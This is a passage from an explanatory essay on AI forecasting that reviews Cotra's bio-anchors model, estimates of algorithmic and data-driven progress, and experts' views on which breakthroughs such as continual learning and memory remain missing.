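Cotra's full model used probability distributions for the FLOP requirements. It gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that this result had been close to her own view, but her median had since moved to 2040.

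This model represents new ideas mainly as a steady improvement in efficiency. Cotra did consider breakthroughs that could make an impossible training problem feasible, but her calculation doesn't include a list of missing abilities or the time needed to discover each one. Someone who thinks continual learning needs an idea nobody has had would have to account for that within the 10 percent assigned to "none of the above", or by assuming much slower improvement.

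### Which assumptions proved wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast. He relied on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it with Epoch's data on what happened afterwards. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computing, but had ignored that developers could make training runs longer. Their largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed. They expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch's figure was 3.0.

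Over ten years, efficiency would increase about 14-fold if it grew 1.3 times a year, and about 59,000-fold if it grew 3.0 times a year.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that a 2019 network could match the 2012 network AlexNet with 44 times fewer training FLOP, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because AlexNet's task was narrow and researchers could work on it directly, which might not be true of transformative AI. But even the original rate is only about a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and Alexander cites later research in which methods improved much faster on harder tasks.

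According to Epoch, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Effective computing power, which also counts better methods, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6, but that is Epoch's figure for growth in computing power alone, so he may have copied the wrong number. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.6 a year. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its predicted date for strong AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

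Critics had noticed some of this earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain trends in price and efficiency. In a December 2023 update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he put his own median at 2030 or earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's model, though complicated, depended on one or two guesses, mainly about Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He also pointed out how little work had gone into the algorithmic estimate.

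Epoch's growth rates are rough measurements, but the date of 2030 is still a forecast. Alexander calls Cotra's median twenty years too late because most forecasters in 2026 expect strong AI sooner, and they could be wrong too. He makes a good case that she underestimated how quickly methods would improve. His case that correcting her numbers gives the right date is much weaker, because the corrected model still relies on her guesses about how much training is enough.

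The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more favorable to brain-based forecasts. Its team thinks that Moravec and other early forecasters who used the brain did surprisingly well compared with what their contemporaries probably believed. But the team no longer uses the brain to estimate how much computing strong AI needs. They extrapolate from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which they consider better evidence. One team member, Daniel Kokotajlo, is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he finds it especially plausible that they fall short in two areas: continual learning and learning from less data. Extrapolating from past results can miss limits like these until progress slows.

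### What actual training runs have used

GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, a third of the raw lifetime figure. Google's PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴. By September 2025, the largest published estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, but Grok 4 could not do everything that a 32-year-old can.

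One explanation is that AI still lacks some ideas. A person learns to drive and hold a job, and remembers last week's meeting, with a five-hundredth of the computation, so the brain may have a much better way of learning. More computing power could make up for some of this difference but perhaps not all, because a system that stops learning once its developers release it will not remember last week's meeting, however long they trained it.

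The anchor may also be too low. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only five times as much. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he considers unlikely but possible, a lifetime takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and the training used a two-thousandth of that. At the bottom of his main range, it used 50,000 lifetimes' worth. Carlsmith's uncertainty is therefore large enough to remove the puzzle or make it a hundred times worse.

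Or training a model may be a different task from growing up. If Zador is right that training has to replace evolution as well as childhood learning, 10²⁴ FLOP is not a fair target. Language models also learn far more languages and subjects than any one person does.

This last explanation is the most convincing account of the gap's general size, because nobody disputes that evolution gives babies a head start. But it may overlap with the first explanation, since part of that head start could be a better way of learning that researchers haven't discovered. The comparison can't distinguish between the two, because under either one, today's methods would use more computation than a brain does.

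Cotra's lifetime median of 10²⁸ FLOP is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But she assumed 2020 methods, and five years of improvement at Epoch's rate of 3.0 times a year would make each FLOP worth about 240 in 2020. Grok 4's training would then equal about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, twelve times her lifetime median. If her definition and Epoch's rate are both right, the lifetime anchor has already proved too low an estimate of how much compute would be enough. This is not very surprising, since she gave it a weight of only 5 percent.

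If effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, it would rise from Grok 4's level to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in a little over five years, or by about the end of 2030. That agrees with Crox's result. Reaching the anchor would require a physical training run about 800 times as large as Grok 4's, and methods that keep improving at the same rate on whatever abilities are still missing.

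### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing mainly that the amount of a resource the brain uses doesn't determine how much an artificial design will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that strong AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He considered that comparison useless because brains and computers use power so differently, and he saw no reason to think that comparing operation counts would work any better.

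Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late as well as poorly supported. If today's methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. As Alexander explains it, Yudkowsky was thinking of paradigm shifts too sudden to count as steady algorithmic progress, like the one that made it possible to build aeroplanes in 1920 when it had been impossible in 1900.

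Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors in *Forecasting Transformative AI* as the best available method for making a best-guess estimate. In a follow-up, he argued that they are more useful for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. If a developer can afford to train a brain-sized network for billions of subjective years, it is hard to believe that the task is still out of reach, and a better idea would only make it cheaper. This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky, but an upper bound on the difficulty is little help in judging whether 2030 is more likely than 2050. The bound isn't certain either, because some abilities might not emerge from today's methods at any affordable size.

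Alexander argues that Cotra's approach worked apart from one bad parameter. Computing power drove progress after 2020, and he doesn't think the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had happened by February 2026. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result, so he thinks the strange anchors do little harm. He also rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a small change during training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon, can still complete a long task, so this evidence could just as well support the short-horizon anchor.

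*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, sides with Yudkowsky. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when each guess is close, because the errors partly cancel. With five guesses, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five if each guess is off by a factor of two, but by a factor of about 30,000 if each is off by a factor of 100. Averaging several anchors helps only if the method for choosing them is sound. The reply doubts the method because nematodes perform more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor, and the thinking of individual worms seems to have very little to do with how humans evolved.

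The reply also argues that there was a shift. From 2024, developers got much better results by letting models do more computation while answering a question (test-time compute). The post argues that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If so, some of the progress that Cotra expected from larger training runs came from a new method instead. The post takes its training figures from a chatbot's summary of Epoch's estimates, so they are weak evidence on their own. A commenter replies that test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, and that it matters much less than the growth in training.

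Yudkowsky was right that we can't work out precisely from the brain how much computing power an artificial design would need. Carlsmith's main range for running a brain spans a factor of 10,000, and Cotra's medians for training span a factor of 10¹³. But Yudkowsky's analogy between computing power and electrical power goes too far. Getting the 20 watts a brain uses has never limited AI researchers, whereas computing power has limited them since Moravec's robots, and systems have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it. Cotra was therefore right to make computing power central to her forecast.

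## How much did past breakthroughs contribute?

Today's AI systems depend on both computing power and the methods researchers devised to use it. People who estimate how many ideas strong AI still needs often start from how many it took to get this far. Carmack saw a handful in a decade of deep learning, though someone else could count dozens over the same period.

### Where one idea ends and the next begins

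Deep learning has many parts. Convolution, which applies one small pattern detector across a whole image, dates from about 1980. Backpropagation, a fast way to work out how each parameter affects the error, became widely known in 1986. Around 2010, researchers found better starting values for the parameters, which made networks with many layers easier to train. Attention (2014) lets a network draw on whichever parts of its input matter most at each step. Residual connections (2015) carry a signal past a layer as well as through it, which made networks of more than a hundred layers practical. A historian could count deep learning as one idea, as these five, or as hundreds by including every technique that has its own paper.

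The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, raises the same difficulty. Most of its parts are older than it is.

| Part of the transformer | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how each parameter affects the error | 1986 |
| Learned word vectors | Represent each word as a list of numbers that training adjusts | 2003 |
| Encoder and decoder | One network reads a sentence and another writes its translation | 2014 |
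| Attention | Finds the most relevant words in the input | 2014 |
| Adam | Adjusts the size of the training steps for each parameter | 2014 |
| Residual connections | Carry signals past a layer | 2015 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 2016 |
| Self-attention | Relates the words of one text to each other | 2016 |
| Multi-head attention | Runs several attention steps side by side | 2017 |
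| No recurrence | Removes the need to read a text one word at a time | 2017 |

The step in the last row was the boldest. The leading language networks of the time were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, invented in 1997), which process words in order, one at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips.

The transformer can therefore reasonably be counted as one breakthrough, two new steps or ten ideas. When Carmack says half a dozen insights remain, he could mean six changes as large as the transformer or six as small as layer normalisation.

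### Measuring an idea in computing power

Researchers can avoid the counting problem by measuring how much computing a new method saves. They choose a level of performance, find how much training it takes to reach that level with the old method and with the new one, and divide:

gain = FLOP needed with the old method ÷ FLOP needed with the new method.

If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is fivefold. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold improvement in image recognition was this kind of gain. For language models, the measure of performance is usually the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen.

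This measure treats every idea as a way to get the same result with less computing, but some ideas do more than that. If an old method stops improving before it matches the new one, no amount of computing will close the gap, and the gain has no finite value. Only such cases strictly fit the definition of a breakthrough as something that computing power and data alone could not have replaced. The measure also misses other useful changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, mention methods that make training more stable, and FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without reducing the number of FLOP.

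Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the combined gain from all new ideas. They started with a formula that relates a model's loss, L, to its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it learned from, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more by a fixed percentage every year. They estimated the percentages by fitting this version to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. The computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

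At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. About 25 ideas could produce that gain if each cut the computing needed by a third (1.5²⁵ ≈ 25,000), but only four or five would be needed if each cut it by nine tenths, so the total doesn't show how many ideas there were. Ho and colleagues also warn that they never saw a gain even half that large between two actual models.

Ho and colleagues separately estimated the gain from the transformer at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46. Because gains multiply, a fair comparison uses their logarithms, and log 7.2 ÷ log 22,000 gives the transformer about 20 percent of the total gain from ideas. By this estimate, the transformer equaled nearly two years of ordinary progress. Computing power contributed more than all the ideas together. It grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they credit the growth in models and datasets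 with 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance.

Their results could be biased because they treated all developers at a given date as having equally good methods, although some were clearly ahead. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption might inflate the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

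### Two changes that grew with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They replaced parts of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the gains listed for individual breakthroughs can exaggerate their combined effect.

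Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100 at this scale. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and compared how quickly each improved. The part of the loss that training can remove followed the rule

loss = A × C^(−a),

where C is the training computation. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The difference looks small, but it means that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in its training. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one. A transformer with most of its later refinements removed had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements helped by about the same factor at every size.

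The other change that grew with scale was a rule about how to spend a training budget. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra computing into larger networks. Two years later DeepMind, with a model called Chinchilla, found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the number of parameters. The larger the budget, the more the older rule wasted. At the computing levels typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains would be:

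| Change | Gain | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain here and 20 percent in Ho and colleagues' study. They modeled its advantage as nearly fixed and attributed the rest of the progress to the passage of time. If the advantage grows with scale, some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from the transformer becoming more useful as budgets rose.

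The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest network had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that such small experiments are weak evidence about models trained with 100,000 times as much computing. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves the total to 485 or almost 36,000. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. The finding that two changes dominate held up in all these variations, so it deserves more trust than the total.

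The total also falls further short of the earlier estimate than Gundlach and colleagues report. They put the gap at 6.5 times, but their total covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, while the earlier estimate of 22,000 covers only nine. If the compute required halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000 times, or 28 times their total. Better data, or many small ideas that nobody tested, would have to account for the difference.

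Their figures count only FLOP, and by that measure developers could have matched the transformer's benefits with more computing power alone, which complicates the definition of a breakthrough. An LSTM would need 3,360 × 1.3 × 10²² ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 model, less than a tenth of what xAI used for Grok 4. This probably would not have worked in practice, because an LSTM has to read each text in order, and a training run that large could take far too long however many chips developers had.

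The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. In one series of ever larger transformers, every model uses mixture of experts, a method that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. A forecaster who uses an old enough baseline will therefore keep finding rapid progress even if researchers no longer have new ideas.

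### How much was better data?

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models learned more from the same text or had better text to learn from. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better text explains most of the gains. He compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

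Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this at small scale. They took a published language model recipe from each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and public datasets from the same years. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on a much larger part of the internet, and its makers had trained a classifier to select the text that would help a model most. The datasets made more difference than the recipes. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. A small experiment would also miss any method that helps only at scale.

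Improving training data can involve real ideas, such as training a classifier to select it, but much of the work is labour. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. If better data explains a large part of past progress, fewer breakthroughs contributed to that progress than the efficiency figures imply, and spending contributed more.

### Why estimates of yearly progress differ so much

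Two studies from December 2025 put the yearly gain well above Ho and colleagues' figure.

| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Selected changes, extrapolated from small experiments |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) | Benchmark scores of the leading models |
| Scher | 16× or 57× | The cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 |

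A gain of 3× a year would cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 27 over three years, and a gain of 57× a year would cut it by a factor of about 185,000.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. To separate computing power from methods, they needed to know how much capability extra computing buys when methods stay the same. They took this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained several sizes of each with the same recipe. On average, multiplying the computing by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability. At a fixed amount of computing, the leading models gained 0.297 units a year, so better methods were worth a factor of

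e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the smallest amount of training that had so far reached each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, and measured how fast that amount fell. It fell by a factor of 57 a year in a weighted average of the levels, and by a factor of 16 in the median. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and some rested on only two or three models. Scher's forecast, which also takes other studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

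Much of the difference between the two studies comes from catch-up progress. Once a leading model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. Distillation very quickly reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but someone has to build the leading model first. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, told Scher that the method overstates even catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But he agreed that 3× a year was too low.

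The studies also cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The later studies include some of the gains from further training, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Anson Ho, who led both Ho studies, estimated with a co-author in a separate analysis for Epoch that this reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Its author, who also worked on both Ho studies, finds that rate hard to reconcile with the models' designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which would imply a million-fold gain, yet their designs are not very different.

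Scher's figure is the least useful for estimating how many ideas strong AI still needs, because it mostly measures how fast others can copy what the leaders have done. The lower figures are more relevant, but they still combine the gains from new ideas with those from better data and the growing benefits of old ideas.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who later joined Carmack's company, drew a different conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that can use more computing power easily win in the long run. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had tried to build in human knowledge of the problem, and simpler systems that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computers improved.

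Sutton attributed the pattern to the length of a research project. Over a few years, the available computing power seems nearly fixed, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes vastly cheaper and general methods work better. He also thought that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover this complexity.

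The usual reply is that the general methods were themselves ideas. Somebody had to invent backpropagation and attention, and convolution even builds in the human knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen this reply. They estimate that an LSTM, which is also a general method that learns from data and improves with more computing, needs hundreds of times as much computing as a transformer to reach the same result. Sutton's lesson is that researchers should look for methods that scale, but it doesn't help them predict which of two such methods will scale better, and the difference may be hard to see at small sizes.

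People also write, select and grade much of the material that models now learn from, so some of the knowledge that researchers once put into the program is now in the data.

Sutton would probably accept most of this. His essay is about what kind of idea to look for, and he has since worked on new ways of learning. If he is right, the missing ideas are likely to be short, general rules, as Carmack expects.

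### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of insights

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the size of the remaining insights on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in 2008. Hanson argued from economics that in most industries, many small improvements add up to more than the few famous inventions, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. He also thought that a mind's power comes mainly from how much it knows, and less from a clever overall design. Later he added that citations are distributed among papers in much the same way in every academic field, which suggests that important ideas are no more concentrated in AI research than elsewhere.

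Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most. He used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His favourite evidence was the human brain, which evolved from an ape's in a few million years. That is too little time for evolution to have added many complicated new parts, but the results included science and spaceflight. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the AlphaGo version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and its design was simpler. Hanson replied that success at one board game is weak evidence about general intelligence.

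The ablations support Yudkowsky's view of design. Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and most of the others each gave less than a twofold gain. Hanson's emphasis on knowledge has also held up well, because the content of a language model comes from trillions of tokens and a lot of patient work on data. But one fairly simple design learns all that content, which he did not expect.

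If large insights drive progress, its pace should jump when one arrives, but the evidence for such jumps is weak. Ho and colleagues found a marked difference between the years before and after the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, but not for the other dates they tried, and they did not consider it strong evidence of a speed-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the leading models began to improve almost twice as fast in about April 2024. That was several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and their method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in artificial data that had none. Even a large insight would produce a fairly smooth trend if its value grew with computing power, because developers would benefit gradually as they built larger models.

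Yudkowsky also thought that one team with the right insight might leave everyone else behind. The transformer did not give Google that kind of lead. Google published the design in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released the first GPT, which used it.

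## How many breakthroughs do researchers say remain, and which?

Some prominent people in AI think no breakthroughs remain, while others want a different foundation for the whole field. They rarely say how large an idea has to be to count as a breakthrough, so their estimates are hard to compare with one another or with Carmack's half-dozen. The estimates also rest on judgment rather than calculation. The abilities these people list as missing are easier to check, because some of those gaps have started to close.

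### From none to a new foundation

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the lowest count. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, he posted that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. In the same post, he mentioned 400,000 graphics processors about to come online. Nvidia makes most of its money from such processors, so his opinion is weak evidence.

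Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects strong AI soon and doesn't name any idea it still needs. In 2025 he predicted that a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. At Davos in January 2026 he said he didn't expect that prediction to be far off, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He expected AI systems that are good at programming and AI research to help build their successors, speeding up each new generation. He said they might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Making chips and training models would still take time, but he found it very hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years.

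Amodei's early date could prove right even if several ideas are still missing, as long as AI systems help find them quickly, so it is poor evidence that few ideas remain. Greg Brockman's estimate that OpenAI was 70 to 80 percent of the way there is also poor evidence, since the remaining 20 to 30 percent could contain the hardest ideas.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". The candidates he named were continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows (the text a model can work with at one time), and better long-term reasoning and planning. Later in the interview, he said that world models, which predict how the world behaves, would also be essential. At Davos, he added the ability to come up with a new question or theory, and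 again said that "one or two missing ingredients" might be needed.

Hassabis's list has six abilities, so his count can be right only if one idea supplies several of them or ordinary improvements supply some. He allows for the second possibility. He said it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, though if pushed he would bet against it. He is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of strong AI, and thinks the only open question is whether they will be all of it.

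Hassabis also sets a very high standard. He wants a system with physical skill and all human cognitive abilities, including those Einstein used to develop general relativity and those Picasso used to create a new kind of art. Hardly anyone could meet that standard. Some of the breakthroughs he has in mind may be necessary only for its most demanding parts, so someone with a lower standard could reasonably count fewer.

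Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He wants to build systems around a learned model of the world, with language as only one part. Hassabis explicitly disagrees with LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who objects to confidence in scaling laws, wants to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to separate items, as people do in algebra and ordinary computer programs do. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of a 2022 debate with Scott Alexander, Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 percent and the chance that it will need symbol manipulation at 80 percent. Alexander's estimates were 60 and 34 percent.

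Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if researchers made a language model one component of a larger system, with a memory for storing and retrieving statements. By that definition, much of the shift may already have happened, because many AI agents now run a language model inside software that saves notes, searches documents and executes programs. His 90 percent may have been a good forecast in 2022, but it is little evidence of how much is still missing.

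Ilya Sutskever's main complaint in a November 2025 interview was that models generalise much worse than people, meaning they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. He doesn't say how many breakthroughs remain.

| Person | Date | What remains | Main gaps named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | September 2026 | Nothing | None |
| Amodei | January 2026 | No missing idea named | None, but chips and training take time |
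| Hassabis | January 2026 | One or two big breakthroughs | Continual learning, memory, context, planning, world models, new theories |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | More research, no number | Generalisation |
| LeCun | February 2025 | A different foundation | World models |
| Marcus | 2022 | A paradigm shift (90 percent likely) | Symbol manipulation |

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Seventy-six percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

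The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave a corporate research group, and about a fifth were students. People at the companies that train the largest models may therefore have had little influence on the result. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions about reasoning, and only 31 percent answered the ones about robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 percent may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

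The wording makes the result hard to interpret. In the winter of 2024–25, "current AI approaches" could have meant only larger language models, or could also have included the new method of training models to reason at length. A company that scales up both and adds a memory system has changed its approach only under the narrower reading. The question also didn't cover how many ideas were missing, so someone who thought one modest addition would be enough could have given the same answer as LeCun.

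According to The Decoder, the panel of 24 researchers wrote in their report that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have. They also found gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. Their list overlaps heavily with the one Hassabis gave ten months later.

Of those who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That result looks weaker since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI has not explained Astra's design in enough detail to show how much of that reasoning is symbolic, but few respondents can have expected a large language model to do this well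 so soon.

### Continual learning

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can use whatever is in its context window during a conversation but doesn't carry what it learned into the next one. Hassabis agreed that this gives today's models something like a "goldfish brain", in his interviewer's words. Unlike a person, who learns how an office runs by working there for six months, a model has at best a file of notes about it.

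Continuing to train a model on each new experience tends to damage what it already knows, because training reduces the error on the new material without protecting older skills that depend on the same parameters. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

DeepMind researchers proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation in 2017. It adds a penalty for changing parameters that matter to earlier tasks:

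L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old tasks. Fᵢ estimates how much performance on the old tasks depends on that parameter, and λ sets how strongly to protect that performance. A parameter that matters little to the old tasks has a small Fᵢ and can change freely. The method let one network learn several Atari games in sequence without losing all its skill at the earlier ones. But fewer parameters remain free as tasks accumulate. Fᵢ is also only a rough estimate.

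Another remedy, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones. It works well, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. A third method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones for each new task or user. That avoids most of the forgetting, but what the model learns each time stays separate, whereas a person can combine what she has learned in several jobs.

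Hassabis cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself, as some of the best earlier work. He wants to combine such methods with large models, but games are much easier than the real world because the rules determine who has won. He called Google's newly released Personal Intelligence feature, which uses a person's own data, a first baby step. He would prefer a technique that changes the model itself over time, and in January 2026 he said nobody had worked out how to do this.

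Practical obstacles could also make the gap in continual learning look more like a missing idea than it is. A full copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a company could hardly store a separate copy for each of a million users. A model that keeps changing after release is also harder to test for safety. Companies might therefore leave continual learning out of their products even if a method worked fairly well in the laboratory. Still, no published method lets a large model learn from months of varied work as reliably as an ordinary employee does, and continual learning is the best candidate on these lists for a real breakthrough.

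### Memory and context

Long contexts take a lot of computation because standard attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so a text a thousand times as long needs a million times as many. A thousand tokens need about 500,000 comparisons, and a million tokens need about 500 billion.

heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* explains Hassabis's complaint by saying that AI treats all information in its context equally, while the brain processes only what is important. Attention does in fact give some tokens far more weight than others. The waste is in comparing all of them first to find out which ones matter. Researchers have reduced it by computing only selected comparisons, or by replacing attention with a running summary of fixed size, which is cheaper but loses detail. Another technique, compaction, has the model summarise a long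 conversation and continue from the summary. It is a simple version of what Hassabis asked for, which was to store "just the important things".

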